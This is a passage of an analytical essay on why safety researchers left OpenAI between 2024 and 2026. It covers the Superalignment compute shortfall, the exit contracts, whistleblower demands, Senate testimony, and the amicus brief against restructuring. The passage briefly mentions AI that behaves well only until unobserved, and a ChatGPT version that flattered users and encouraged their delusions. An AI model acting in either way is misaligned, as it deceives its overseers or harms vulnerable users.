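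In their statement, Altman and Brockman said nothing about computing power or the Superalignment team, and they didn't answer the charge that products came first. thezvi couldn't find any new information in it. But it does show where they disagreed with Leike. They thought that nobody could foresee every problem, so a company needs a "very tight feedback loop", which includes learning from models already in use. This is iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and fixing what goes wrong. Leike wanted more of the preparation done before the next generation arrived. Iterative deployment works well for faults that show up in use and can be repaired afterwards, but it works badly for a system that behaves well until it no longer has to, which was the kind Superalignment existed to study.

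### The missing computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it then had, over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had failed to keep this promise by May 2024. A member of the team told TechCrunch that the company had often turned down requests for even a fraction of that amount. Two years later, the New Yorker reported that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary.

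OpenAI had promised only a fifth of the computing power it owned in July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as it bought more chips. One observer thought the amount might be quite small by 2027. But growth can't explain the New Yorker's figure. Even if OpenAI's computing power had tripled during the team's ten months, a fifth of the original amount would still have been almost 7 per cent of the total. OpenAI could say that it had meant to hand over most of the computing power later, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years left. In a letter that summer, several US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

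The shortage also makes it hard to judge the team's research. The Superalignment team of about 20 people had less than a quarter of its planned time and perhaps a tenth of its promised resources, so its failure to solve the problem is poor evidence that the approach was wrong. But one outsider quoted by thezvi thought that "superalignment" and weak-to-strong generalisation were terrible ways to think about controlling neural networks, and was glad to see the resources go elsewhere.

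### The exit contracts

On the day of Leike's thread, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. She had seen the company's exit agreement, which forbade them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed.

The contract had force because much of OpenAI employees' pay came as profit participation units, which give the holder a share of future profits. For many employees, these units were worth more than their salary. Employees could sell them only at sales that OpenAI organised. New employees signed papers requiring them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, which they had already earned.

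A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so few people worried about the line about a release when they joined. The document OpenAI gave them when they left contained much more, including a promise not to criticise the company, even based on public information. Piper pointed out that a former employee might break this promise by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest research paper was poor. People who signed still had reason to be careful, because OpenAI could exclude them from its equity sales.

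Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose units that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of no one who had refused before him.

OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. On 18 May Altman apologised for the provision, said that he hadn't known about it and should have, and invited worried former employees to contact him. Within days Vox had obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity, though a signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day deadline. In a message to employees, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox,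 Kwon said that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. The threat was central to how OpenAI treated departing employees for about five years.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, which meant Kokotajlo would keep his after all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released them from the promise not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual provision also stops the company from criticising the employee. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so some of those who knew most may have remained bound.

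Saunders had meant to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He wrote that the contract completely broke his trust. He said it mattered for safety because, if a member of the committee that advised Altman on risky releases had objected to one, OpenAI could have fired that person and then threatened their equity to stop them from telling the public or the government.

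### Silence before May 2024

Because of the contracts, the silence of former staff in the years when they said little is hardly evidence that they were content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people who leave have serious criticisms, and that half of these critics would speak up if they were free to. When someone leaves and says nothing, the chance that they are a critic falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If a contract keeps 19 out of 20 critics quiet, the chance falls only to 49 per cent. Praise isn't much better as evidence, because the contracts allowed it.

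thezvi went further and advised readers to assume that everyone who had ever worked at OpenAI had signed, including Christiano and Amodei. That is too sweeping. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who left in 2024, said that he was under no such obligation. Christiano had written in public in 2022 that OpenAI had sped up AI without adequately considering the downsides, which a contract like this would have forbidden. The suspicion fits the vague accounts of Anthropic's founders better, though they may simply have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

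Readers can also infer too much from silence. When Saunders announced his resignation without giving a reason, some readers on LessWrong suspected that he and others were hiding something dramatic. Another thought the cause might be office politics, and another guessed that people left because of "a lot of more subtle problems" rather than a single damning fact. What former employees said after May supports this last guess. They complained about resources, security and dishonest leadership, and none of them revealed a secret disaster.

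### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name. The other six from OpenAI signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. The other two signatories, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Three prominent AI researchers, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

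They asked AI companies to agree to four things:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people had earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
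- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the matter had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Companies were bound to dislike the last request most, because it would leave employees to judge when other ways of raising concerns had failed. The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, people should try it first.

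The letter doesn't discuss whether anyone's research had been worthwhile. Its signatories included Ziegler, first author of the paper that brought RLHF to GPT-2, and Hilton. Less than two years earlier, Hilton had defended OpenAI against misconceptions, writing that its leaders understood the danger and cared about it. Now he was asking for protection from companies like it. He could still have believed that managers mean well while not wanting them to decide who may criticise them, but his stance towards OpenAI had changed a great deal.

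### John Schulman's different account

After Leike left, John Schulman, who had led the ChatGPT team, took over OpenAI's work on the safety of future systems, which no longer had a dedicated team. OpenAI had been his only employer since he finished his doctorate. Less than three months later, in August, he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment", return to hands-on technical work and be among people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support. According to NBC DFW, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

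That seems to contradict Leike, but both men may have been telling the truth. OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed and may have become more generous over the summer. Kokotajlo said in August that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

The two may also have had different research in mind. "Alignment" can mean getting ChatGPT to follow instructions, which customers will pay for, or controlling systems smarter than any human, which won't bring in revenue soon. A company could fund the first well and neglect the second. Even if they meant the same research, Leike was measuring OpenAI's effort against what he thought the danger required, and leaders committed to investing in that research could still invest far less than he thought necessary.

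Schulman had reasons to be polite about a company he had helped found, and Leike was about to join a competitor when he wrote his thread. Neither man gave a figure that can be checked, so their statements can't settle whether OpenAI's support was adequate. The other reports support Leike's complaint about computing power, so it is the more credible of the two statements for the period up to May.

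Leike and Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work in succession, described the company's support quite differently, but within three months both decided that they would rather do this work at Anthropic. Schulman's explanation also suggests that money isn't enough to keep alignment researchers, because they want colleagues who care about the same problems. OpenAI had been losing those colleagues since February. Its quarrel with Leike may therefore have led Schulman to leave too, even if Schulman had no quarrel of his own. But his choice isn't a strong recommendation of Anthropic, which he left after about half a year for a start-up that Murati had founded.

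### Kokotajlo's count

In late August Kokotajlo told Fortune that, by his estimate, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left in the past several months, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. He said the departures hadn't been coordinated and that he thought it was "just people sort of individually giving up".

This was one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and OpenAI gave no figure in the statement that Fortune printed. Part of the estimate can be checked. In May, thezvi had listed seven safety researchers who had left within about six months: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe, who had led the InstructGPT team. Goldman's article names eight more: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Schulman and Todor Markov, who called Altman "a person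 of low integrity" in a 2025 court brief (Fortune, 2025). That makes 15 names, close to the 14 or so that Kokotajlo's figures imply. The figure of 30 is much harder to check because it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety.

The count is also weaker evidence about motives than the headlines suggested. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he said he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI had dismissed two of the fifteen, and the reason Schulman gave for leaving had nothing to do with giving up.

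Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June that most OpenAI employees appeared content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. People who stay have less reason to explain themselves in public, so published statements will make any company look worse than its staff think it is. But an engineer who works on ChatGPT's voice has no special knowledge of whether OpenAI could control a superintelligence. If Kokotajlo's figures are roughly right, about half of the people who did have that knowledge had left.

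### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard from several AI insiders, including Saunders. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he says he resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would "make responsible decisions about AGI" by itself. He thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international programming competition. OpenAI's previous systems would have failed to qualify for it, but its new model, o1, had just reached gold-medal standard.

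His most useful evidence concerned security. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The claim is specific, he was in a position to know, and it is consistent with Aschenbrenner's.

He was more even-handed about tests for dangerous abilities. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of them but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and he feared that it would miss something important in a future model. He gave no example of a test that OpenAI had cut short, but he mentioned that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had reported this itself, so at least some of its tests were working.

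Saunders also came close to judging his own team's search for ways to supervise smarter systems. "Ultimately, we had to figure it out as we went along", he told the senators, and he called this terrifying when a catastrophe was possible. He said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

This is accurate for Leike, but Sutskever had never given that reason in public, and Saunders had left three months before either of them. It is also uncertain how much more the team would have achieved with its full share of computing power. More chips would have allowed more experiments, but Saunders had just said that nobody knows how to make AGI safe, and nobody could have known in 2023 how many experiments it would take to learn how.

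He didn't think replacing OpenAI's managers would be enough, because every company in the industry had the same incentive to hurry. He asked the senators to require outside testing before and after a model's release, and to give employees who see a problem legal protection and someone in government to call.

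## October 2024 to the end of 2025: readiness staff explain why they left

Between October 2024 and January 2025, four people who had worked on policy and readiness at OpenAI announced that they had left or were leaving. Miles Brundage was the first, followed by Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, who had all worked with him. They wrote more calmly than Leike had in May and said more about what people in their kind of job could still achieve. Together, their explanations form an argument for leaving that none of them set out in full.

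### Miles Brundage

Brundage called advising OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness "essentially my dream job". He gave three reasons for leaving it and found it hard to say which mattered most.

He left partly because OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

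He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. He was sure that working closely with colleagues had affected his judgment somewhat, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. This became more pressing when he changed his mind about forecasting. He used to argue that many sensible policies didn't depend on exactly when powerful AI would arrive. By 2024 he believed that most policymakers act only when a problem looks urgent, and people often dismiss urgent warnings from AI companies as hype.

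His other reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where it fell short. He didn't say how much of this advice they had followed, which mostly determines how much an adviser's work improves safety.

Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question and left it open, because the answer would depend on the company's safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He considered recent appointments to the board a step in the right direction, but expected the remaining gaps to keep him working on AI policy for the rest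 of his career.

He took a similar view of the company when he advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. He thought the law settled so few questions about advanced AI that the staff had to settle many of them, and that each person's care and influence on the culture mattered. He thought this was especially true of people working on safety and security, but also of those who build products while pushing the company in a safer direction. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* quotes his parting warning to colleagues that OpenAI "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink".

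Altman, Kwon and others commented on drafts of the post, so it contains what someone leaving on good terms was willing to say in front of management. OpenAI had also offered his next organisation money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review the organisation's publications. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. A reader later found plenty of harsh words for OpenAI on his blog.

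### The end of the AGI Readiness team

In a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, Adler described the team's origins. It grew out of a governance team that had worked on regulating the most advanced AI, on computing power as a means of control, and on tests for dangerous abilities. Its members thought they had been "pretty successful" at bringing these subjects to policymakers' attention, and looked for questions further ahead. They asked what would have to be in place for everyone to benefit, and for society to avoid destabilising shocks, if OpenAI or anyone else built AGI.

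Adler's main project there was personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. He thought the internet would need something like this once AI agents could do almost everything a person can do on a computer. The work was useful to the world, but OpenAI would not need it for any product soon.

When Brundage left, OpenAI spread the team's members across the company. Its economists, who had recently separated from it, went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Other members joined various teams, and some projects passed to Josh Achiam, who was building a group called Mission Alignment. Brundage didn't say who would advise the board on readiness after he left.

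Campbell resigned a few weeks later, after almost three and a half years at OpenAI. She had joined to help set up safety rules for customers building products on its models. Later she worked on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents and the question of whether AI systems might be sentient. According to Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell*, she led a team called Policy Frontiers, which tried to anticipate important policy problems that others neglected.

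In her message to colleagues, she said she was glad that OpenAI had supported such "slightly weird" research. But after Brundage left and the team disbanded, she no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there, and she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively outside the company. She was also unsettled by "some of the shifts" of the past year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture.

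Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* attributes her decision to leave to Brundage's exit. She didn't specify the shifts, but her parting advice gives some idea of them. She reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and asked them to say true things even when inconvenient and to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. She probably thought some colleagues weren't already doing this, but her advice isn't evidence about any particular decision.

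Brundage gave up a job he could have kept, but Campbell left after OpenAI had broken up her team. She might have stayed if OpenAI had kept the team.

### Richard Ngo

Ngo had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in 2021, where he reported to Brundage. He announced his departure in November 2024, three weeks after Brundage, and told colleagues that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, Data Center Dynamics reported. He said he had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI "would benefit the world long-term".

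He didn't say that his work had been useless or harmful. A researcher who trusts the company's leaders less should expect less good to come of the same research. Few others who left linked their view of OpenAI so directly to their view of their own work. He didn't name the events that troubled him, but the twelve months he mentioned went back to Altman's dismissal and return.

He also wrote that the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission seemed well on track, but that he had gradually realised how much harder it was to help make AGI go well. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* notes that the message wasn't entirely negative, since he had "really enjoyed" his time there.

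In a later forum discussion, Ngo said that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in his decision to leave, but bad safety policies had not. He thought it was really hard to know at this stage which policies a company should have, though he clearly wanted better security. He described many of the policies that he and other safety advocates had pushed as "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged performance that everyone treats as real. He meant that a company could show goodwill by accepting a burdensome policy, even if the policy did little to make anyone safer.

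This is an unusually frank judgment of his own efforts. It is also a reason for some caution about the safety promises that other former employees helped secure. A promise that is valuable mainly as a sign of good faith loses most of that value once people stop trusting the leaders who made it.

### Steven Adler and the race

Adler left at the end of 2024, after four years, and announced it on X in January 2025. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab knew how to align AGI, and that racing faster made it less likely that anyone would learn how in time. According to Nolan, Adler also wondered whether humanity would survive until he was old enough to retire.

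He thought the companies were stuck because even if one wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. On the day of this post, Altman said, in response to progress by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

Adler had seen a small version of this in his first job at OpenAI, deciding what customers could do with its models and detecting forbidden uses. When a rival allowed some use without a safeguard, that was a serious argument for OpenAI to allow it too. Suppose three companies all block a risky use, and one stops. Anyone who wants it can now go to that company, so the second can argue that lifting its own block adds almost no risk. The third then has an even stronger case. Each company, except perhaps the first, can conclude that it did little harm, but all three have dropped the safeguard.

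He wanted companies to admit that they were taking risks they would rather avoid, instead of claiming that their safety practices were good enough. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is unable to slow down or unwilling to. One test is whether it supports rules that would also bind its competitors. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 counts against it on this test, though the company could reply that a California law doesn't slow down a laboratory in China.

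Adler also judged the first content filter he worked on to be very inaccurate. He improved it by changing how confident it had to be before it flagged something, then worked on better replacements. He and Campbell later led OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. Adler was proud that the governance team had helped make such tests normal, but thought they didn't go far enough, because he saw no good plan for what to do after a test showed that a model was dangerous.

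### The essay on erotica and mental health

Adler wrote about his first job in an essay for the New York Times in October 2025. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reworded reprint, recounts how his team discovered in spring 2021 that a customer's text-based role-playing game was producing a great deal of sexual material, some of it involving children or violence. Both users and the AI initiated it. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. The company had no good way to manage them, and Adler's team worried about how attached users became to chatbots, particularly those with mental health problems.

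On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler doubted that the problems had been mitigated and asked for proof. "People deserve more than just a company's word that it has addressed safety issues", he wrote (quoted in Tangermann, *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*).

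Adler's best evidence concerned a different decision, OpenAI's release in spring 2025 of a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions. OpenAI later withdrew that version and admitted that it had not tested it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adler said that people had known about this problem for years and that a test for it cost less than $10 in computing power. At that price, a shortage of resources is unlikely to explain why OpenAI didn't run one.

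Adler had less evidence on whether OpenAI had fixed the problems by October, because he had left before it introduced the new tools that Altman credited. But he argued that the public couldn't tell either. In the week of the essay, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Adler called this a "great first step" but complained that it included no earlier figures, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the rates were falling. He suggested regular reports, perhaps every three months, like those YouTube and Reddit already publish on other safety matters.

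Altman had defended the plan before the essay appeared, telling early critics that OpenAI isn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That reply addresses the objection that erotica is immoral, but not Adler's objection or that of the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who argued that parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age checks to keep children out (Fortune, 2025). The published estimates came closer to meeting Adler's demand, and would have come much closer if they had included a year of earlier figures.

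### Whether safety researchers do more good outside

Brundage, Campbell, Ngo and Adler emphasised different things, but one can combine their reasons into an argument about marginal value, the difference that one more person makes:

1. Whether advanced AI goes well depends increasingly on matters that no single company controls, such as laws, shared standards and the race between companies.
2. People outside the companies can influence these matters more than employees can, because they can publish freely and others have more reason to trust them.
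3. Inside OpenAI, another year of the same person's work would add relatively little, because the person has already given most of their advice, or the company no longer has a place for the work, or its leaders may not use it well.
4. The person will therefore do more good outside.

Adler's account of the race supports the claim about matters beyond one company's control, and Brundage argues for independence in his post. The claim about work inside OpenAI, which draws on Brundage, Campbell and Ngo, is the easiest to dispute because staying has advantages that an outsider can't easily replace.

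Employees can see models before the public does. Brundage expected to miss out on some of this information, but he thought the laboratories' models were not far ahead of those anyone could use, and that public evidence was enough to show that policymakers should hurry. Adler found that even people working on AGI readiness sometimes didn't know which model was coming next or what it would be able to do. OpenAI had restricted information so tightly that he would not take a lack of objections from staff as a sign that all was well.

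A safety job is less valuable when information is restricted, but access still matters. Adler worried that companies would use their most powerful systems internally for sensitive work before outsiders knew the systems existed. If that happens, a well-placed employee might be the only person able to warn outsiders. The value of access therefore varies a great deal between jobs, and it may be quite small for a policy researcher who isn't told about the next model.

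Influence on launches is a better reason to stay. Adler led the early work on deploying GPT-4, starting before the model finished training, and helped improve the tools that blocked harmful uses. Someone inside the company has to run any test that outsiders want done before a release. In 2025, a sycophancy test before the launch would have helped ChatGPT's users more than an essay six months later, if the person running the test could have delayed the launch.

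Staff also need allies to delay anything. Adler said employees could once raise concerns anonymously with colleagues and see what others thought, but that OpenAI had lost the means to do this as it grew. He connected this with Ngo's analysis of coups and other political change, written after Ngo left, which emphasizes people's uncertainty about what others believe. An employee who privately disagrees with a launch may do nothing because she wrongly thinks she is the only one.

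How much good a researcher does by staying also depends on who would replace her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she does 10 units of good a year at OpenAI and would do 6 outside. If OpenAI would replace her with someone who does 7, staying adds only 3, so she should leave. If it wouldn't replace her, staying adds the full 10, so she should stay.

The AGI Readiness team looks more like the second case, because OpenAI broke it up instead of appointing a new head, though some of its work continued elsewhere in the company. It's unclear whether the team ended because Brundage left or would have ended soon anyway. If his departure was the cause, he should weigh Campbell's lost position against the independence he gained.

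By this reasoning, several people can each be right to leave even if their departures together have a bad result. As a group shrinks, each remaining member should become more valuable because there are fewer of them, but they also have fewer colleagues to help them get anything done. The loss of colleagues seems to have mattered more to Campbell.

The argument is therefore good for policy researchers but much weaker for people who test models or can delay a launch. Brundage made nearly the same distinction. He thought policy research was more often better done outside OpenAI than safety and security work was, but that the company still needed some people inside who would push for good policies. His decision to leave is consistent with his advice to join if they concern different jobs.

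### Auditing and other work outside

Brundage's next project fits the argument best. In 2025 he co-founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he launched publicly in January 2026 alongside a paper on auditing written with more than 30 others. Fortune (2026) summarized AVERI's idea as not letting companies "grade their own homework". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defined an audit as an outside check of AI developers' safety and security claims and an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards.

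AVERI researches how to make such audits work and how to get every leading developer to accept them. In the 2025 podcast, Adler had already described Brundage's principle that people should be able to check that an AI company is acting safely even if they actively mistrust the people who run it. That would partly solve the problem that had troubled Ngo, because people would no longer have to take a company's safety practices on trust.

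By April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) were discussing in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare interview, how to audit whole companies instead of individual models. This makes sense given former staff's complaints, because testing a finished model can't show whether an engineer could have stolen it, a risk Saunders had warned about, or whether the company used it internally for months before anyone tested it.

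Brundage had to leave OpenAI to do this work, because an employee could write about auditing but couldn't audit the company independently. He also advised organisations such as Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. But launching an institute and publishing a paper don't yet make AI safer. An audit that led a company to fix a serious fault would be better evidence that he was right to leave. Auditors also need access to a company's inner workings, and where no law requires an audit, the company decides how much access they get.

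Adler became an independent researcher and started a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He proposed a minimum testing period for new models and joined other former employees in a court brief about OpenAI's nonprofit control. He later discussed international rules and audits before the training of superintelligent models in the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)*. It is hard to imagine OpenAI letting an employee publish the essay on erotica, so leaving clearly allowed him to tell the public more. It is less clear whether this changed what OpenAI did, since the company released its mental health estimates before the essay came out.

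Ngo planned mostly independent research on governance and alignment. Campbell left without choosing a new role, and wanted to rest, write and find out where the biggest gaps in AI safety and policy were. Her decision is therefore better evidence of what she could no longer do at OpenAI than of the value of any particular job outside.

Adler and Brundage were useful as outside critics largely because of their years at OpenAI. Adler could challenge Altman on erotica partly because he had dealt with the same problem in 2021, and Brundage had helped write rules of the kind he now wanted others to check. But someone who left in 2024 doesn't know first-hand how OpenAI tested its models in 2026, so well-informed outside criticism depends on other people still taking the jobs these four left.

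## 2025 to mid-2026: did safety staff lend OpenAI credibility?

A safety researcher who joins OpenAI can improve its reputation even if the research fails. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court that the company had used its stated principles to attract idealistic staff and had never let them limit what it did. If he was right, safety staff may have strengthened a company that many of them came to distrust.

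### The legitimacy argument

The argument has four steps, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI hired respected safety researchers and made promises that mattered to them. | Public statements, internal talks, job offers |
| Recruits, officials or investors trusted OpenAI more as a result. | People who say they chose OpenAI for this reason, or officials and investors who gave it as a reason for a decision |
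| Their trust made OpenAI stronger than it would otherwise have been. | Engineers it could not have hired, rules it would have faced, or money it could not have raised |
| The researchers did not restrain OpenAI enough to make up for this. | Broken promises, weighed against releases that OpenAI delayed or changed because of them |

All of this could be true even if no one at OpenAI was dishonest, because a promise that the company makes sincerely and drops five years later attracts the same recruits as one it never meant to keep.

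OpenAI can benefit from a reputation for safety without making the world worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this reputation attracts 20 good engineers, 18 of whom would otherwise have joined another AI laboratory. The field as a whole gains only two engineers. Whether it matters that the other 18 joined OpenAI depends mostly on whether the laboratories they turned down were more careful.

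### The brief by twelve former employees

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money. In 2024 he sued the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that a dozen former employees filed an amicus brief on his side on 11 April 2025. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed it for them.

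In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) names all twelve and notes that most had held jobs in AI safety, alignment research or policy. Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo and Girish Sastry had worked on policy, governance or readiness. Saunders had worked on alignment. Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu had co-written the InstructGPT paper. The other two were Markov and Neil Chowdhury.

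They objected to a plan OpenAI announced in December 2024. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the business that sells ChatGPT, and profits for investors and employees were capped. Under the plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that is supposed to balance profit with social goals. The nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it.

The signatories argued that this would make the OpenAI Charter unenforceable. The Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, put OpenAI's duty to humanity first. One clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project cares about safety and is close to building AGI. The signatories wrote that a company controlled by shareholders "can no longer credibly commit" to this. Its shareholders would want it to race ahead, perhaps by cutting corners on safety.

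The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that they also wrote that nonprofit control was a critical condition of their involvement, and that OpenAI had promoted it especially to candidates who worried about safety. Some had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit to keep development ethical. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) adds that, according to the signatories, Altman told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was critical.

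This is good evidence that OpenAI's promises helped it hire safety researchers, because several of those researchers say so. Similarly, Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA, said that emails released through Musk's lawsuit showed the founders had chosen the nonprofit form largely to attract recruits.

But the legitimacy argument also depends on whether other people trusted OpenAI because safety researchers worked there, and the signatories offered little evidence that they did. An engineer who joined to build larger models may have cared more about the computers, the colleagues or the pay. To find out, somebody would have to ask engineers why they joined, preferably before they had reason to defend or regret the decision.

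Safety researchers who turned down Anthropic for OpenAI gave OpenAI skills and a good name that Anthropic would otherwise have gained. OpenAI's promises did harm by drawing them away if Anthropic was the more careful company, but their choices did little to change the danger if the two were about equally careful.

### Regulators and investors

The signatories also cited Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he said that the nonprofit controlled the company and that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". At the same hearing, he said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, including tests for dangerous abilities and red teaming by outsiders. Brundage's and Adler's colleagues had done this work, and Altman was using it to reassure lawmakers.

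OpenAI clearly tried to gain trust from its safety work, but it is much less clear that this helped it avoid any regulation. Neither the signatories nor Markov named a senator or official who supported a weaker rule because of what Altman said, and the claim would need that evidence. Congress might have passed no law on advanced AI in 2023 regardless of what he told it. OpenAI's public promises also gave officials something to hold it to, as when senators asked in 2024 about the computing power it had pledged to Superalignment.

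The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's public-interest commitments helped it raise money. Musk testified in 2026 that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company and had deliberately chosen a nonprofit "for the public good", so its mission presumably helped to bring in his donations. But by 2025, some of the funding from investors depended on OpenAI completing a reorganisation by the end of the year that, as then planned, would take control away from the nonprofit. These investors may still have valued staff who made OpenAI's models more reliable, but it is hard to argue that they invested because of the promises that had attracted the twelve signatories.

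### Todor Markov's declaration

Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, added his own three-page declaration. He did not believe Altman's claim not to have known about the threat to equity in the exit contracts. Markov concluded that Altman had directly lied to employees and was therefore probably lying about other important things, including his commitment to the Charter.

He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic staff while "providing no real check" on OpenAI's growth. The restructuring plan further convinced him that the company had used its Charter and mission to manipulate employees and the public.

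Of the twelve, Markov came closest to making the full legitimacy argument. But his claim was about motives, which are harder to prove than effects. Even if Altman lied about the contracts, he could have believed in the Charter in 2018 and changed his mind when OpenAI needed billions of dollars. Markov's account is more useful as evidence of how the Charter affected employees, because he was one of them.

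He had a personal stake on both sides of the case. He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that he only wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

Markov did not discuss whether his own research had made OpenAI safer or more dangerous, and neither did the others in what they wrote about the Charter. They presented themselves as people the company had misled. If the legitimacy argument is right, they also unintentionally helped to mislead others.

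### OpenAI's answer and the judge's ruling

OpenAI told Fortune that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same, but it did not respond directly to what Markov had said about Altman. It pointed out that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the signatories now worked, and Musk's AI company, xAI.

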